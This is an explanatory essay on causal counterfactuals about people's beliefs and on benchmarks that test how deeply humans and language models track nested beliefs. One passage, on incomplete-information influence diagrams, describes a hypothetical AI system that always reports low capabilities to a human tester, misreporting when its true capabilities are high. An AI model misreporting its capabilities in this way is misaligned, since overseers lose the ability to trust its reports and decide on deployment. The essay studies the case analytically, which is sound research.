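The three rungs of Pearl's "ladder of causation" are observing something, bringing it about, and asking what would have happened given what did happen. In the model above, observing that Ben sent no copy and making him send no copy give the same probability, 0.4. The two probabilities differ if Ben knows Ana's character and relies on it. Suppose he leaves Carla off the email with probability 0.6 when Ana is considerate and 0.2 when she isn't.

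- If we see that Ben has not copied Carla, this is evidence that Ana is considerate. The probability that Carla finds the room is (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 2/3.
- If we make Ben leave Carla off, his choice is no longer evidence about Ana, and the probability is 0.4.
- If Ben hid the copy, Ana wrote a note, and we ask what would have happened without the copy, the probability is 1.

A language model that has learned which events tend to go together could get the first answer right and the other two wrong.

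People are also less regular than the model's Ana. Suppose an inconsiderate Ana still writes a note on one day in ten, when she is in a good mood. The note now raises the probability that she is considerate only to 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.87. Under Pearl's method, Carla would still certainly have found the room, because Ana's mood that day is one of the hidden facts and carries over into the altered story. If we kept Ana's character but redrew her mood, Carla's probability of finding the room would be about 0.88. If we redrew both, it would be 0.46.

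*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) treats this as a choice for whoever builds the model. Its framework lets the actual and counterfactual worlds share everything, nothing, or anything in between, whereas the standard method by definition makes them share as much as possible. Keeping Ana's mood seems right for a question about a particular afternoon, but not for one about what she would generally do.

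### Does anyone know about the change?

When we change part of a story and ask what people would have believed, the people in the story don't have to know about the change. But they would have heard about some changes and acted differently as a result. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these cases in causal games, which are causal models where some variables are decisions that people make in pursuit of their own goals. Each person has a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation they might face. People know about a "pre-policy" change when they choose their policies. A "post-policy" change comes after they have chosen, so their policies stay the same.

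Their main example is a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. Going lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and getting a job raises either's by 5. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. It can see whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy.

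If the worker has to go to university and the firm knows this, the firm learns nothing about laziness from the degree. Hiring then earns the firm 0.5 on average, while rejecting loses it 0.5, so it hires. The worker's expected payoff is 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, or 3.5.

If the firm doesn't know, it keeps whatever policy it had. In some equilibria of the original game, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, nobody goes to university. The firm's policy towards graduates then has no effect, so it could be to hire all of them or none. The worker's expected payoff could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues point out that the difference lies in what people know when they decide, not in the order of events.

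The same thing happens in Ana's office. The answer to "What if Ben had always sent Carla hidden copies?" depends on whether he kept the habit secret. If he did, Ana would still have thought Carla was uninformed and written her note. If the whole office knew about it, Ana would have assumed that Carla had heard, even with no other name on the email. Her belief would then depend on Ben's reputation as well as on the names she could see, so the equation for her belief would have to change too.

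Another difficulty is that there may be several equilibria. Suppose Ben had cancelled the meeting, and Ana and Carla each wanted to go to whichever room the other chose. Both going to Room 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Room 2. Their goals alone don't determine where they would have gone, so Hammond and colleagues give a set of answers to such a question.

What actually happened may narrow the set of possibilities, and the paper describes two ways of using it. The "simplicity principle" is to work out every policy again after the change. The "closest possible world principle" is to keep any policy that the change could not have affected. The paper mostly uses the first, though it acknowledges that this can discard relevant information. For example, if Ana and Carla had always met in Room 1, most people would expect them to go there again, which is closer to the second principle.

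### When people misunderstand the situation

Causal games assume that everyone knows which game they are playing. Ana doesn't, because she has not allowed for hidden copies.

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) shows a game's chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows for what affects what and who sees what. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025), each agent has a "subjective" diagram, which can be wrong, and beliefs about which diagrams the other agents have. Those diagrams come with further beliefs. The agents' beliefs need not come from a shared starting point, although most work on such games assumes that they do.

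In their example, a human is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The human can see the true level and will deploy the system only if its report is honest. The system's diagram wrongly represents the test as a check for dangerous capabilities and omits the arrow from the true level to the human's decision. According to that diagram, the best policy is always to report low capabilities. The system does so, and the human does not deploy it when its capabilities are actually high.

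The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With a correct diagram, it would have reported honestly and received 1. This counterfactual corrects a mistaken belief and keeps the human's access and preferences the same.

Ordinary equilibrium is a poor guide here because it only requires each agent to respond well to the others' policies in situations that agent considers possible. The human knows the system's diagram is wrong, so the human's policy for the imagined game can be anything, even acting at random. The system would then have to expect random behavior from someone it takes to be rational. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore cut off the beliefs about beliefs at a finite depth, find the best policy at the deepest level and work upwards, so that each agent expects sensible behavior from the others.

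They don't define counterfactual questions for these diagrams, but the moved meeting shows what a definition would have to cover. Asking "What if Ana had known about hidden copies?" changes her diagram but not Ben's email. She would no longer be sure that Carla was uninformed, though she might still have written the note. We would also have to decide whether Ben knew that Ana knew about them. If he did, he might have phoned Carla instead.

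### Working back to a different past

"If Ana hadn't written the note, what would she have thought about Carla?" If we intervene on the note, Ana would still have thought Carla was uninformed. She would also still have been considerate, so nothing would explain why she didn't write it.

Many people would understand the question differently. They would assume that if Ana didn't write, there must have been a reason, such as seeing Carla's name on the email. This is called backtracking. As von Kügelgen and colleagues explain, backtracking keeps every causal law and changes the background facts until they produce the supposed event, whereas an intervention keeps the background facts and overrides one of the laws.

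Their first example is numerical. X equals its own background value, Y equals X plus a background value, and Z equals X plus Y plus a background value. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the three background values must be 1, 1 and −1. If we intervene to make Y equal 3, X stays at 1 and Z becomes 3. If we backtrack, something before Y has to change, and there are many possibilities:

- Raise only Y's own background value. X stays at 1 and Z is 3.
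- Raise only X. X becomes 2 and Z is 4.
- Raise each by half. X becomes 1.5 and Z is 3.5.

To choose between these or average them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over the altered background facts given the actual ones. The modeler has to supply this distribution, which would normally favor small changes.

One such distribution, which they credit to Lucas and Kemp, keeps each background fact with some fixed probability and otherwise redraws it from its prior. If that probability is 0.5 for the moved meeting, and Ben copies people openly half the time, then in the altered story Ana has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of being inconsiderate, and the copy has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of being open. At least one of these must be true for Ana not to write, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.475. Given that she doesn't write, the probability that she thought Carla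 knew is therefore 0.25 / 0.475, or about 0.53, compared with zero under the intervention.

Psychologists have found that people use both readings. Gerstenberg and colleagues, cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues, found that people backtracked more when asked about the causes of the supposed event, and that most did not backtrack when asked about its effects. Wording can also distinguish the two readings. Park and colleagues, for example, contrast a student "forced" to attend a revision class with one "observed" to attend. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that a modeler can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by choosing which variables to hold fixed, so the readings are closer than they look.

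Backtracking can't answer some counterfactual questions, such as "What if Ana had thought Carla knew, even though Ben hid the copy?" In the five-variable model, no background facts produce that combination. We can answer the question by intervening on Ana's belief instead.

Backtracking also can't show who influenced whom. Suppose Ana and Carla are always in the same mood, either because Ana picks up Carla's mood or because both react to Ben's news. If we backtrack, the answer to "If Carla had been cheerful, would Ana have been?" is yes in both cases. If we intervene on Carla's mood, the answer is yes in the first case and no in the second. So we usually need interventions to answer questions about how one person's view shapes another's.

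### Can we change a role and nothing else?

When we intervene on a model, we assume that we can change one part and leave the other equations as they are. This assumption, known as modularity, seems reasonable when we change a name on an email, but less clearly so when we ask what would have happened if Ana and Carla had been strangers.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that modularity fails for social categories such as sex and race. Their first example is a causal model with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Suppose we intervene so that all Catholics go to a Saturday Shabbat service instead. If modularity held, "Catholic" would still mean what it meant before and have all its other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, just as hydrogen atoms are part of what makes a molecule water,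 so its relation to the category is constitutive rather than causal.

Pearl applies counterfactuals to a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments. Pearl's diagram has one path directly from sex to admission and another through choice of department. To measure direct discrimination, we hold the department fixed and change the applicant's sex.

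Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the two arrows are not separate mechanisms. Part of what it means to be a woman in that society is that others see mathematics as a subject for men and steer women elsewhere. Removing that pattern changes what the category means, and we then have no reason to expect employers or admissions officers to respond to it as they do now. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reviews a wider literature and similarly concludes that social categories often may not allow a suitable intervention.

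Pearl replied to earlier critics of modularity that we can reason about an intervention without being able to carry it out. This is fair, since nobody can go back and change Ben's email either. But it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection about categories, which is that after the intervention we would be talking about something else, as we would be if we removed a hydrogen atom from a water molecule.

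A better reply is to change what one person is told. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who doesn't go to Mass, and see what the decision-maker does. They deny that this isolates the effect of the category in society at large, but many social counterfactuals aren't about that effect. If we ask what Ana would have done if she had thought Carla was the head of the department, we change one of Ana's beliefs but not what "head of the department" means. Nested beliefs are about how people see each other, so this reply covers many of the questions we might want to ask.

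We can also change several related facts together. Part of being strangers is having no shared history and not knowing each other's habits. If we make Ana and Carla strangers but leave what Ana knows about Carla unchanged, Ana is a stranger who knows Carla well, which is close to a contradiction. If we instead suppose that Ana joined the office that morning and had never met Carla, their history and Ana's knowledge change together, and we can work out what happens next.

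Neither reply works for every question. Suppose Ana's colleagues expect women to look after the others, and the same expectation has shaped her since childhood. If we ask "Would Ana have written the note if she had been a man?", it isn't obvious when in her life to make the change. If we make it at birth, we have to invent another life for her, and perhaps another job, but if we make it that morning, we get a man with a woman's upbringing. The objection seems right here, and it is better to ask something narrower, such as whether Ben would have expected a note from a male colleague.

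### Asking the question properly

"Would Ana have warned Carla if they had been strangers?" leaves too much open. Here is a version that someone could answer:

Ben emailed Ana with a hidden copy to Carla, and Ana wrote a note. Suppose Ana had joined the office that morning and had never met Carla, and that all three knew this. Ana has the same character, knows that Carla is due at the meeting, and knows nothing about hidden copies. Ben sends the same email. Just after reading it, would Ana have thought that Carla expected Room 1, and would she have written the note?

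This is a lot longer, but each addition affects the answer:

- **What actually happened.** Without the note, we would have only the prior probability that Ana is considerate.
- **What changes, and from when.** "Strangers" could mean that they had never met, or that they had met and forgotten each other.
- **What stays the same.** If being new also made Ana too shy to write, her character would not be enough to predict the note.
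- **Who knows about the change.** If Ben knew that Ana was new, he might have asked her to tell people. The question rules this out by fixing his email.
- **How each person understands the situation.** If Ana knew about hidden copies, she might not have thought that Carla expected Room 1.
- **Whose belief we want, and at what moment.** Ana's belief about Carla is different before and after she sends the note.

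Two further choices matter only for some questions. If the supposed event is something a person did or thought, as in "if Ana hadn't written", we have to say whether to keep the person's reasons and suppose they acted or thought differently anyway, or to look for new reasons that would explain the change. If people could have settled into more than one pattern of behavior, we need a rule for choosing one, or we have to accept more than one answer.

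## How deep can people and models reason about nested beliefs?

The number of layers of nested belief that people and AI models can follow limits which social counterfactuals they can answer. Estimates for adults range from about two layers to at least seven. Much of the disagreement comes from test questions that people can get right without following the whole chain of beliefs, and tests of AI models have the same problem.

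### Four layers, then seven

In 1998 Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall tested 77 undergraduates on short stories about social situations. Some questions were only about facts in the stories, while others were about nested thoughts and wishes. Errors on the nested questions rose steeply at fifth order (as counted here), but errors on the factual questions did not. Later studies with versions of this test, known as the Imposing Memory Task, also found that performance dropped after fourth order.

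*The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* lists many faults in that test. Of its 50 questions about mental states, 13 combined several short chains that were counted as one long chain. For example, a statement about what Simon imagines Betty wants and what he imagines Edward wants has two second-order parts that a reader can check separately. For seven questions, the story didn't give enough information to find the answer.

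To avoid these faults, the researchers wrote four new stories with up to seven layers. Actors performed one version of each story, and a narrator told the other. The 66 students could watch a story as often as they liked until the questions began. They then chose between two videos that differed only in who knew, felt or wanted what. In one pair, Stephen either knows or doesn't know that Elaine knows how Bernard feels about dating her. The students chose correctly about 90% of the time, with no clear decline from first order to seventh. They did become less confident as the order rose.

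This would make nested beliefs an exception to the usual limits on people's recursive thinking. Speakers rarely put more than one clause inside another, and players of strategy games usually think only one or two steps ahead. In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) suspected that the test questions were too easy.

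### Blocking the shortcuts

Wilson and colleagues object that people can follow part of a chain and still give the right answer. One question from an earlier study concerns Frank, who goes shopping for his housemates and leaves the list at home. It names nine nested mental states, and the right answer is "false". A reader could start from the first mental state and stop early, or start from the last and work only part of the way back. Fourteen of the sixteen possible partial chains also give "false". Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions in that study and in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading*. The rest had other weaknesses, such as ambiguous pronouns.

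They wrote two new stories in which most partial chains give a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden. It is then moved behind a bush, under the car and into the house, while different members of his family come and go. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The answer is the box. Readers who start from Gran and stop early get a wrong answer that depends on where they stop. For example, Gran thinks the drawing is in the study, while Dad thinks Gran thinks it is in the kitchen. Readers who start from Peter and stop after one or two believers are also wrong, but those who stop after three or four happen to be right, so even this question can be answered correctly without following the whole chain.

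In the first experiment, 66 adults answered one fifth-order question on each of two older stories and the two new ones. They chose from seven options, and the story stayed on the screen. They got 80% right on the older stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give about 14%. Offering a $4 bonus for a perfect score made no significant difference.

A second experiment used only the new stories. One group of 30 got 15% right. Another group of 30 got 45% right with a lot of help: a £10 bonus for a perfect score, encouragement to take their time and use pen and paper, and easier questions that built up to the fifth-order one. We can't tell which kind of help raised the score. Even in this group, the first- and second-order questions were the only ones that most people got right on both stories.

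The new stories were also harder because they had five characters instead of four, and one was much longer than the others. This may explain why some adults missed second-order questions, even though many children of five or six pass simpler ones. But nobody had to remember the story, and the drop from 80% to 17% is too large for one extra character to explain. These results are better evidence about fifth-order reasoning than the earlier 90%, because someone who stops reasoning before the fifth level usually answers wrong.

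These results don't show that fifth-order reasoning is beyond adults, since the group with help did much better than chance on one of the two stories. People may also do better when they watch a scene than when they read one. Testing this would require filmed stories that block the partial chains. For now, *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025), a commentary on Dunbar's theory that human social life depends on ever deeper nesting, seems right to call the evidence for that theory weak.

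### Why depth is hard, and how people get by

Wilson and colleagues give a formula for how quickly the possibilities multiply. If there are A people and L places, the number of possible chains with R believers, including where each believer thinks the thing is, is

AL × (AL − L)ᴿ⁻¹.

The first believer can be any of A people with any of L beliefs. Each later believer can be anyone except the previous one, again with any of L beliefs. For three people and two rooms, as in the moved meeting, this gives 6 possibilities at first order, 24 at second order and 1,536 at fifth order.

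People don't have to search all of these, and they may often not need the full chain. If everyone in an office heard the same announcement, working out what one colleague thinks also gives the right answer about what the others think that colleague thinks. A good novelist can build a complicated set of beliefs one step at a time, much as the easier questions did in the second experiment.

Repetition can help as well. In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reason this through and expect the others to do the same, the only sensible choice is 0. Most people pick a number between 20 and 35 the first time, which suggests about two steps of reasoning. Getting below 1 in a single round would take at least twelve steps, but over many rounds people's choices drift towards 0. Each round's result gives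 them a new starting point, so they can approach 0 a few steps at a time.

### GPT-4 and the "adult level"

Yufan Wu and others published Hi-ToM, an early test of how well models reason about nested beliefs, in 2023. It has 120 stories, with questions about where an object really is and then where characters think it is, up to fourth-order beliefs. Each question has fifteen answer options. The models of the time did worse as the order rose.

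Street and colleagues reported more impressive results with a test called MoToMQA. It has seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "true" and "false" as the next word, so no model could reason in writing before answering. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement.

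GPT-4 got 88.6% of the mental-state statements right and people got 90.4% right, which was not a significant difference. Google's Flan-PaLM got 84.3%. Three other models scored between 50% and 59%, and one of them, LaMDA, answered "true" every time.

The paper also concludes that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth level, the highest it tested, by 92.9% to 82.1%, but the researchers' own test found no significant difference. The scores were 52 and 46 out of 56, based on 14 statements that were each tested under four slightly different conditions. The only significant difference was at the fifth level, where people beat GPT-4 by 98.2% to 82.1%.

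Street and colleagues scored people by majority vote, so a statement counted as answered correctly if more than half of the people who saw it judged it right. A crowd can score 100% this way even if 40% of its members get every statement wrong. "Adult level" here therefore means the level of a crowd of adults, which may be well above that of a typical adult.

Oddly, people did significantly better at the fifth level than at the fourth, and GPT-4 did better at the sixth than at the fourth. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at the fifth level, and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. But the higher-level statements may not have required deeper reasoning.

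### Counting the events behind a question

*Beyond Belief Nesting* gives a way to check, using effective order, the number of distinct events needed to settle a chain of beliefs. Suppose a question q names k believers and asks about some fact x, such as the room. We take each prefix in turn: the first believer alone, then the first two, and so on up to all k. For each prefix, we find the latest event that settles it. If sⱼ is the event that settles the first j believers, the effective order is the number of different events on the list:

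r(q, x) = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}| ≤ k.

The last event that set a single believer's own belief determines their view. For a longer prefix of the chain of believers, the determining event is the last one that the first believer knows about and that, as far as they can tell, reached the next believer, and so on along the chain. A question has full effective order (r = k) if a different event determines each prefix.

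Here is the calculation for "Where does Carla think Ana thinks Carla thinks the meeting is?", just after Ben's email and before any note.

| Prefix | Hidden copy | Open copy |
|---|---|---|
| Carla thinks | Email: Room 2 | Email: Room 2 |
| Carla thinks that Ana thinks | Email: Room 2 | Email: Room 2 |
| Carla thinks that Ana thinks that Carla thinks | Original arrangement: Room 1 | Email: Room 2 |
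| **Effective order** | **2** | **1** |

The question is worded the same in both columns. With the open copy, someone who knows only that everybody saw the email can answer it, and could answer a tenth-order question just as easily.

A third-order question with full effective order requires one more event. Suppose that after Ben sends the email with the hidden copy, only he learns that a burst pipe has forced the meeting into Room 3. Where does Ben think Ana thinks Carla thinks the meeting is? Ben thinks it is in Room 3, because of the pipe. He thinks Ana thinks it is in Room 2, because of the email. He thinks Ana thinks Carla thinks it is in Room 1, because of the original arrangement. With three believers, the question now depends on three events, and anyone who stops at Ben's own belief, or at what he thinks Ana believes, gets the wrong room.

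### Older questions are shallower than they look

The researchers used this measure to check Hi-ToM. The last column of the table gives the share of questions whose answer matches either the answer for a shorter prefix or the object's real location.

| Order | Mean effective order | Questions with full effective order | Answer matches a simpler one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
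| 3 | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% |

Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions have full effective order, and 89 of the 120 need no more than two events. Two other tests, ToMi and ExploreToM, stop at second order. Of the second-order questions checked, 36.2% in ToMi and 6.6% in ExploreToM have full effective order.

Layers collapse in three ways, which the moved meeting can illustrate:

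- **Two believers share an event.** If Ben copies Carla openly, one email settles what all three think about each other. This accounts for 54% of the collapsed layers in Hi-ToM.
- **Someone misses an event that doesn't matter.** Carla might miss an email that changes the time of the meeting but not the room. She and Ana have then seen different things, but not about the room. This accounts for 33%.
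- **Someone reports the nested belief.** If Ben tells a friend, "Ana thinks Carla still expects Room 1", that one remark can settle several layers at once. This accounts for the other 13%.

Another, more basic problem with Hi-ToM is that its official answers are sometimes inconsistent. Each question appears twice, with different instructions to the model, and the two official answers disagree for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. A model that gives the same answer both times to one of these questions is therefore marked wrong at least once. No such conflicts occur below second order.

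The results for MoToMQA are similar. Its levels count the respondent and mental verbs that sit side by side, so even level 6, the highest, contains only third- and fourth-order statements. Mean effective order rises from 1.00 at level 2 to 1.50 at levels 4 and 5 and 2.00 at level 6. No statement above level 3 has full effective order. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three believers, the story states the nested belief outright. These figures are approximate because a language model did the annotation.

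GPT-4's 92.9% therefore came from statements that needed about two events on average. The fourth and fifth levels have the same mean effective order, so people could have done better at the fifth because of the particular statements, and we don't need a new mental process to explain the difference.

### A test with nothing collapsed

The same paper introduces HopToM, a set of questions that do have full effective order. The researchers decided who would learn what, and who would know about it, before they wrote any stories. They made 10 basic plots, using devices such as secret observation, deception, honest mistakes and news that arrives late. They then made 10 variants of each plot, with different names, settings and objects. Writing each variant as both a narrative and a dialogue gave 200 texts.

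Each text has five "certified" questions, one at each order from first to fifth, which the researchers checked to confirm that each requires reasoning at its full order. It also has four control questions, in which layers of belief collapse or the answer matches that of a simpler question. Respondents write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

In September 2026 the researchers tested four models on the certified questions using direct prompting, in which a model answers without extended reasoning beforehand. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through the problem in its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with results from a small study of people.

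| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct prompting* | | | | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean of the four | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| *Chain-of-thought prompting* | | | | | |
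| Mean of the four | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| *People, answering from memory* | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

In reasoning mode, where the models write out extended reasoning before answering, their mean score was 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The fourth-order score is about three times the 20% they got when answering directly, so 20% is not the limit of what they can do. Even in reasoning mode, though, they got about two in five of these questions wrong.

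The chain-of-thought scores cover only the narratives, while the direct-prompting scores also cover dialogues. This makes little difference to the comparison, because each model's overall direct-prompting score was within about two percentage points of its score on the narratives alone.

The slight rise in accuracy from fourth-order to fifth-order questions for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 may come from how the test works. In the certified questions, each extra believer makes the answer depend on an earlier event, so the answer to a fifth-order question is usually one of the first places in the story. A model that names an early place therefore has a good chance of being right.

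The same four models averaged 73.3% on all Hi-ToM questions with chain-of-thought prompting and 55.2% on HopToM's certified narrative questions. The tests differ in several ways, including Hi-ToM's multiple-choice format, so effective order may explain only part of the gap.

### How models go wrong

Models often make the mistake that Wilson and colleagues designed their stories to catch. The researchers examined two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, again with direct prompting. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were the right answer for a shorter prefix of the belief chain. In the burst-pipe story, this would be like answering "Room 2" because Ben thinks Ana expects the meeting to be there. Interventions on the models' internals also suggest that these errors come from using evidence about a shorter chain.

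Some certified questions still have a shortcut, because two different events can lead to the same place. On certified questions of second order or higher, Gemma got 64% right when a shortcut gave the right answer and 10% when none did. Qwen's scores were 56% and 10%.

The answer format can matter even more than the order. The researchers also ran the narrative questions as multiple choice, with seven options and direct prompting. On the certified questions, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell slightly. The researchers note that options can give clues and let a model rule out wrong answers, but this doesn't explain why they helped one model so much and another so little. Until someone explains this difference, Claude's low score on open questions is poor evidence of how well it can track beliefs.

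### People did poorly too

Twenty people from an online panel in China answered questions on three of the HopToM stories. At second order, they got 31.7% of certified questions and 76.7% of controls right. At fourth order, these scores fell to 6.7% and 41.7%. So people, like models, seem to do better when a simpler line of reasoning gives the right answer.

We shouldn't conclude that models are better than people at reasoning about nested beliefs, because the participants couldn't reread the story, while the models had the text available as they answered. Each order also had only three certified questions, so 6.7% means 4 right answers out of 60. People did much better at third order than at second, probably because of the particular questions. Repeating the study with the stories on the screen would be more informative. Wilson and colleagues kept their own stories on the screen and still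 found scores near chance at fifth order, so memory is unlikely to be the whole problem.

People were also poor judges of how well they were doing. Each person tended to be more confident about the answers they got right, but people who were more confident overall weren't more accurate.

### What effective order leaves out

A question can have full effective order and still be easy. Suppose the burst pipe sends the meeting back to Room 1 instead of into Room 3. The question about where Ben thinks that Ana thinks that Carla thinks the meeting is still needs three events, and the answer is still Room 1. But Ben now also thinks the meeting is in Room 1, and he is right. Someone who ignores Ana and Carla, or who just gives the meeting's actual location, therefore answers correctly. This is why the researchers recommend using control questions and reporting results separately for questions where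 these answers coincide.

Effective order also doesn't measure the least reasoning needed to get the right answer. In the Room 3 version, we can leave Ben out and get the same answer, because Ana thinks that Carla thinks the meeting is in Room 1, and Ben is right about what Ana thinks. Effective order leaves out this shorter chain because every prefix begins with the first believer, Ben. Wilson and colleagues also checked chains that start from the other end, and a good test should check both kinds.

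Effective order also doesn't handle degrees of belief, because it assumes that each person holds a definite belief until some event replaces it. When Ana sees Carla walking towards Room 2, she may become a little more confident that Carla knows about the move without being sure. No single event settles what Ana thinks, so there is nothing to count. The researchers leave uncertainty, partial trust and beliefs inferred from indirect clues for future work.

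We also don't know how often real conversations require fourth- or fifth-order reasoning that can't be reduced to fewer levels. If they rarely do, a model that fails on HopToM could still be a good assistant most of the time. The failures would matter most where people deliberately keep things from each other, as in a negotiation or an office where people are secretly copied on emails.

### Other recent tests

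Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, gave 12 models 11,117 questions from nine existing tests. Five of the models were "typed decision models", which choose from a list and give a probability for each option instead of writing text. One of these, Jev, had the highest overall score, at 73.2%. On 154 questions from Hi-ToM, it scored 59.7%, behind GPT-5.6-Luna at 64.9% and just ahead of a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 55.8%. These scores are weak evidence of how deeply the models can reason, because so few Hi-ToM questions have full effective order and some have conflicting official answers. Jev's confidence was informative, though, as it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9 on only 33 of the Hi-ToM questions and got all 33 right.

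Another approach is to ask models to write out every character's beliefs. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) does this with 895 short stories. In one task, a model lists the facts of the story and what each character believes. In another, it gets a ready-made list and labels each belief, for example as true or false, or as private or shared. The full set has 22,343 entries.

On the first task, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.63 out of 100. The score combines the share of a model's list that was correct with the share of the reference list it found. Models were better at listing plain facts than at saying who believed them. Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but still listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was away. Gemma-3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering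 questions about the same stories, so doing well at one task does not reliably predict doing well at the other.

On OmniToM's labelling task, models labelled 72.2% of first-order beliefs correctly, compared with 75.3% of beliefs at second order and above. They had more trouble with who had access to a piece of information than with depth, especially when several characters shared the information. However, only 0.5% of the entries are third-order and none are higher, so OmniToM provides little evidence about deep nesting.

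The exact scores are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after the researchers had checked it against human annotations of 21 stories. GPT-5 judged the matches. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

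## Can models follow beliefs as they change over time?

Most of the tests so far ask what people believe at one point in a story. In the moved meeting, Ana first thinks that Carla expects Room 1. After sending her note, she thinks that Carla expects Room 2. If we ask only about the end of the story, the right answer is "Room 2". That is also where the meeting is, so someone who ignored Ana would still get it right. New information often replaces a false belief with a true one, so it is easy to answer a question about the latest belief correctly just by knowing the facts.

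To check that someone has followed the change, we can set three tasks:

- Say what Ana thinks now: that Carla expects Room 2.
- Say what she thought before: that Carla expected Room 1.
- Say when her belief changed: when she sent the note.

Answering social counterfactuals requires the second task. Ana wrote her note because she held a belief that an open copy would have prevented. By the end of the story, she no longer holds that belief. Someone who remembers only her latest belief can't explain why she wrote the note, and so can't say what would have made it unnecessary. The timing also matters, because if Ana had written the note after finding out that Carla knew, she would have had a different reason for writing it.

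### Before, after and when

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested all three tasks with a benchmark named DToM-Track. A language model, LLaMA-3-70B, played both sides of many conversations. Each speaker had a role, a goal and some private information. Before each remark, the speaker wrote a thought that the other speaker couldn't see. The researchers planned the changes of mind in advance. At the chosen turn, they told the speaker the old and new beliefs, and the speaker signalled the change with words like "Actually" or "Wait".

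In one example, Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. The manager knows that bookings require 24 hours' notice, and Alex learns this at turn 4. The questions ask what Alex believed before learning this, what Alex believes afterward, and when the belief changed. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The researchers tested six models on the full set of 5,794 questions.

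| Question | Number | Mean accuracy | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 591 | 67.5% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| What does the person believe after the change? | 527 | 63.9% | 71.3% | 55.0% |
| What did the person believe at a given turn? | 1,807 | 50.1% | 65.5% | 30.2% |
| What does one person think the other believes? | 768 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 34.0% |
| What does one person wrongly assume about the other? | 1,761 | 44.7% | 59.2% | 34.0% |
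| What did the person believe before the change? | 340 | 27.7% | 40.9% | 12.1% |

Every model scored at least 25 points lower on beliefs before a change than on beliefs after it. The two smallest models scored 12.1% and 15.6% on the earlier beliefs, well below chance, so they weren't just guessing. They were probably choosing the new belief, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the models gave.

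I would expect a model that only reports the facts to show some of this gap, because Alex's earlier belief is false and the later one is true.

 But such a model should do just as badly on the questions about wrong assumptions, and the six averaged 44.7% on those.

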